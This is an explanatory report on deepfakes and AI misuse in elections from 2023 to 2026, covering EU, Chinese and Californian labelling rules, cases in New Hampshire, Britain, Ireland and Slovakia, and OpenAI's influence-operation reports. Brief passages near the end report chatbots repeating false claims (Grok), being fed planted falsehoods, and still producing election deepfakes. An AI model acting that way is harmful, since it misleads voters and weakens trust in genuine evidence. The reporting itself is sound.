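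Organisations and professionals who use AI to make deepfakes have a separate duty to disclose them clearly by the time a person first sees or hears them. A hidden watermark or metadata is not enough. Works that are clearly artistic or satirical need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Act's definition of a deepfake is broader than the usual one and includes realistic fakes of places and events, so it could cover the Haifa video.

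The Act's biggest gap for elections is its exemption for personal use. In an example from the European Commission, someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media has no duty under Article 50 to label them. Someone who regularly earns money this way does have to label them. The company that provides the generator must still mark the file, but if the mark is in the metadata, a screenshot won't preserve it.

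In June 2026, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. OpenAI and Meta have signed its section on marking. Neither TikTok nor ByteDance was among the 266 signatories that the European Commission (2026) listed on 18 November. The two companies may comply by other means, but can expect more questions from regulators.

On 2 December the EU also began to ban "nudification" systems, which make fake nude images of real people, and systems capable of generating child sexual abuse material. Labelling the output is not a defence against the ban. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

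China has required both visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated content since September 2025. A California law with a start date of 2 August 2026 requires large AI providers to embed hidden disclosures in their images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. From January 2027, the state is due to require large platforms to show users any provenance data they find in a file and to forbid them from knowingly removing it.

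## What deepfakes did in elections in 2024 and since

Criddle's June 2024 article on the DeepMind study reported a fear that deepfakes could sway voters. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* describes how they could also keep people from voting or make them distrust genuine recordings. Each harm needs its own evidence because, for example, a fake announcement that an election has been called off could keep people at home without changing their opinion of any candidate.

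### New Hampshire, Britain and Ireland

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, robocalls with an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice tried to keep Democrats from voting by telling them to save their vote for November, as if they could not vote in both elections. The state's attorney general estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 calls went out. *Promise and Peril* (Jackson and Harper, 2025) cites the robocalls as an example of a predicted risk that became real.

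Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, admitted commissioning the calls and said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, but in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. Biden won the primary easily as a write-in candidate, so the calls did not change the winner, but they may have kept some people at home.

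Many deepfakes of Rishi Sunak promoted a fraudulent investment scheme rather than trying to influence voters. In January 2024 the communications firm Fenimore Harper reported 143 such adverts on Facebook in about a month, which may have reached as many as 400,000 people. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, confirmed only 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the general election campaign, according to Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Sunak's Conservatives had trailed Labour by around 20 points in the polls for months before they lost, so deepfakes are unlikely to explain his defeat.

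The Irish video was a more serious attempt to mislead voters. On 21 October 2025, three days before Ireland's presidential election, accounts called "RTE News AI" posted a fake report in the style of the national broadcaster, RTÉ. It announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn, the election was cancelled and her opponent, Heather Humphreys, was the winner. *Irish Presidential Election 2025* (2025), a joint study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) and an Irish group, the Hope and Courage Collective, called the video highly convincing. It had none of the garbled text or out-of-sync sound that often gives fakes away. Another candidate, Jim Gavin, really had withdrawn on 5 October, which may have made the story easier to believe.

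YouTube's copy of the video had an AI label, but Facebook's did not. The researchers found 43 election posts with AI-generated media, and only 14 per cent, or about six, had a label. Most were low quality. Connolly still won the election with about 63 per cent of the valid vote.

Published view counts for the video differ partly because it appeared on both YouTube and Facebook, which define a view differently. A count made a few hours after posting misses later views, and a count for one post leaves out other copies. ISD also published a much larger figure, 5.6 million, but this is for views of false and misleading election posts on X, TikTok and YouTube over six weeks, not views of the video. The researchers counted posts with AI-generated media separately. None of these figures measures how many different people watched the video or how many believed it.

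### The case that the danger was overstated

As early as April 2024, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, found it striking "how little these tools have been used on a systematic basis" to disrupt elections. GovTech, a news site about technology in government, pointed out that Meta has an interest in minimising the problem. Clegg also spoke before most of the year's largest elections, including those in India, Britain and the United States.

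But independent researchers agreed with him. In May the Alan Turing Institute reported AI interference in just 19 of more than 100 national elections since 2023. It found no clear sign that the results differed significantly from what polls had predicted.

Simon and Altay reviewed the whole year and concluded that people had overestimated AI's influence on elections. The table gives some of the figures they collected from academics, Meta, fact-checkers such as Logically Facts, and the News Literacy Project, an American education nonprofit.

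| Where | Material examined | AI-generated share |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Bangladesh | Content checked by professional fact-checkers | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |
| United States | Election misinformation tracked by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |
| Meta's platforms | Fact-checked misinformation during the 2024 elections | Under 1% |
| Several countries | 1,695 fact-checks by Logically Facts | 1.35% |

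These percentages count items rather than views, and fact-checkers can only count AI content they notice and have time to check. They may well have missed pictures like the unlabelled ones of invented veterans on Facebook. But the figures are low in several countries, and the undercount would have to be enormous to hide the flood of fakes many people had predicted.

Simon and Altay argue that AI had little effect because persuading voters is hard, whatever the technology. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments that found campaign contact and advertising had zero effect, on average, on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, a campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 adverts over eight months, and the effects on turnout were small.

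They also argue that people who want false stories have always been able to find plenty, and that an old photograph with a false caption is often good enough. A fake has to compete for attention with everything else online. People who do see it judge it partly by who posted it, so a poor-quality phone video from the BBC will have more impact than a polished one from a stranger.

The Connolly video counts against this last argument because it imitated RTÉ to exploit people's trust in the broadcaster. The advertising experiments are also a poor guide to fakes of this kind. Political adverts are meant to change people's opinions, whereas the robocalls and the Irish video gave people false information about the election itself. Someone who believes their candidate has withdrawn may stay at home even though they still prefer that candidate.

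### Why it is hard to show that one fake changed a result

Two days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a fake recording that seemed to implicate a pro-European candidate in electoral fraud went viral. His party lost to one friendlier to Russia, and some commentators called it the first election swung by a deepfake. Simon and Altay point out that many Slovaks already distrusted their institutions and sympathised with Russia, which could explain both why the recording spread and why his party lost. Many who shared it may never have considered voting for him.

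A deepfake's effect on an election result is hard to measure, because ballots are secret and nobody can rerun the election without the fake. Researchers can compare the result with earlier polls, but this would reveal only a large effect. Suppose that 5 per cent of voters see a deepfake and one in 20 of them switches from one leading candidate to the other. That is only 0.25 per cent of all voters, but it moves the gap between the candidates by half a percentage point, because each switch takes a vote from one and gives it to the other. Such a shift could decide a very close election, but polls are often wrong by several times as much.

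Simon and Altay accept this limit. They think the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects but not subtler ones, and they want much better data.

Effects on turnout should be easier to measure in the United States, where public records show who voted, though not for whom. Someone with a list of the phone numbers that the New Hampshire robocalls reached could compare turnout among the owners of those numbers with turnout among similar voters who weren't called. The comparison would be imperfect because news reports warned many voters about the calls before primary day.

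### The audiences of influence operations

OpenAI's reports on influence operations, which are coordinated and usually covert efforts to shape public opinion, at first supported the sceptics. The May 2024 report that Criddle mentioned described five operations, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel, that used OpenAI's tools mainly to write posts and comments. OpenAI rated their impact on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for a campaign confined to a single community or platform, to 6, for one that triggers a policy response or another concrete action, such as violence. None scored higher than 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024).

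Some operations OpenAI exposed in 2026 were equally unsuccessful. In June it described China-linked accounts that had used ChatGPT to make comments and cartoons about American data centres and electricity prices. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the campaign's own activity. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator who devised the Breakout Scale before joining the company, told reporters that the operation had tried to interfere in an existing debate about data centres, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*.

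A Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August was more elaborate. It promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community that published an index of countries' sovereignty that favoured Russia. OpenAI sampled 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. The operators' social media posts typically got few views, but their Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) put the campaign at the lower end of Category 3.

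The latest report, from 8 October 2026, describes two operations that reached further. Russian operatives ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there, though some of their work seemed intended to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. They used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

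In one case, the operators said they had posed as education officials in Lima, Peru, and emailed schools telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press. OpenAI placed the operation in Category 5, its highest rating so far, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

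The other operation, from Iran, placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4. It rated the operation's social media comments only Category 2 because few people responded to them. One of the outlets that published the articles had almost 2 million Facebook followers, though far fewer people may have read them.

These ratings cover whole operations, so they don't isolate what AI contributed. The Russian operatives used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to a superior, and OpenAI warned that the operatives took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI also sees only operations that use its products, and may not catch all of those. Among the 30 operations it has exposed, those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. This fits Simon and Altay's argument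 that an audience's trust in the source matters more than how polished the content is.

### Ardi Janjeva and trust in genuine evidence

Ardi Janjeva of the Alan Turing Institute told the Financial Times that deepfakes could do harm even if their effect on voting was uncertain. According to Ars Technica's reprint of Criddle's article, Janjeva was especially concerned that AI-generated content could contaminate public information and distort people's understanding of society and politics. Janjeva said this distortion "may be harder to spot in the immediate term" and is a long-term risk to democracy.

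In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake a photograph of a crowd at one of her rallies. People who believed him noted that the crowd wasn't reflected in her plane, but the Atlantic Council (2024) explained that the plane was angled away from the crowd. Thousands of people had attended the rally, and journalists had taken their own photographs. The liar's dividend is greater when a recording is private, because there may be no other witnesses.

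Research on how deepfakes affect trust is still limited. In a small German experiment that Simon and Altay describe, people who had seen deepfakes found all types of media less credible, even after the researchers told them the clips were fake. Simon and Altay see little evidence that such doubt has become widespread outside experiments. They add that politicians have always denied embarrassing facts, and that AI may give them only a slightly better excuse.

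Simon and Altay also cite an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. They use it to argue that voters are not gullible. But the finding also gives some support to Janjeva's concern, because deepfakes could make this scepticism worse. Janjeva's argument is plausible, but testing it would require tracking people's trust in genuine recordings for years and separating the effect of AI from the other reasons people distrust politicians and the press.

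### The elections of 2025 and 2026

The Alan Turing Institute went on to study AI misuse in 2025, a year with more than 100 national elections. Stockwell (2025), in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, describes financial scams, attempts to reduce turnout and more sophisticated disinformation that is harder to debunk. Some political parties made the problem worse, as did people who planted false material for chatbots to repeat. The findings do not show that AI misuse changed any election result.

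Chatbots can also spread false claims when no one is trying to manipulate them. During the Irish campaign, people falsely linked Connolly to a state agency that managed bad property loans, because a former member of its board had the same name as her husband. X's chatbot, Grok, repeated the claim without mentioning the mistaken identity, according to ISD.

AI-generated adverts became a normal part of campaigning in the US midterms of November 2026. In October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, said it had identified 220 of them worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. The project considered this total too low because AI is hard to detect, according to *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), an explainer from China's state news agency, Xinhua. Much of the material carried no disclosure that AI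 had made it.

Some of these adverts were plainly deepfakes. One showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. Another showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards with slogans such as "Celebrate 9/11".

The $137 million shows how much campaigns used AI but doesn't measure how many votes it won them. In late October, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the adverts' effect was yet to be seen and that no federal rules covered the use of AI in politics. If AI adverts work about as well as ordinary ones, the earlier experiments suggest they changed few votes. Researchers could test this by comparing areas where a candidate ran an AI-generated advert with similar areas where the same candidate ran a conventional one.

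Experts also worried that voters would start to doubt what was real, as Walker (2026) reported in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*. The Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and again in October. According to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, the chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even content they had made themselves. In a survey that Xinhua cited, one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot.
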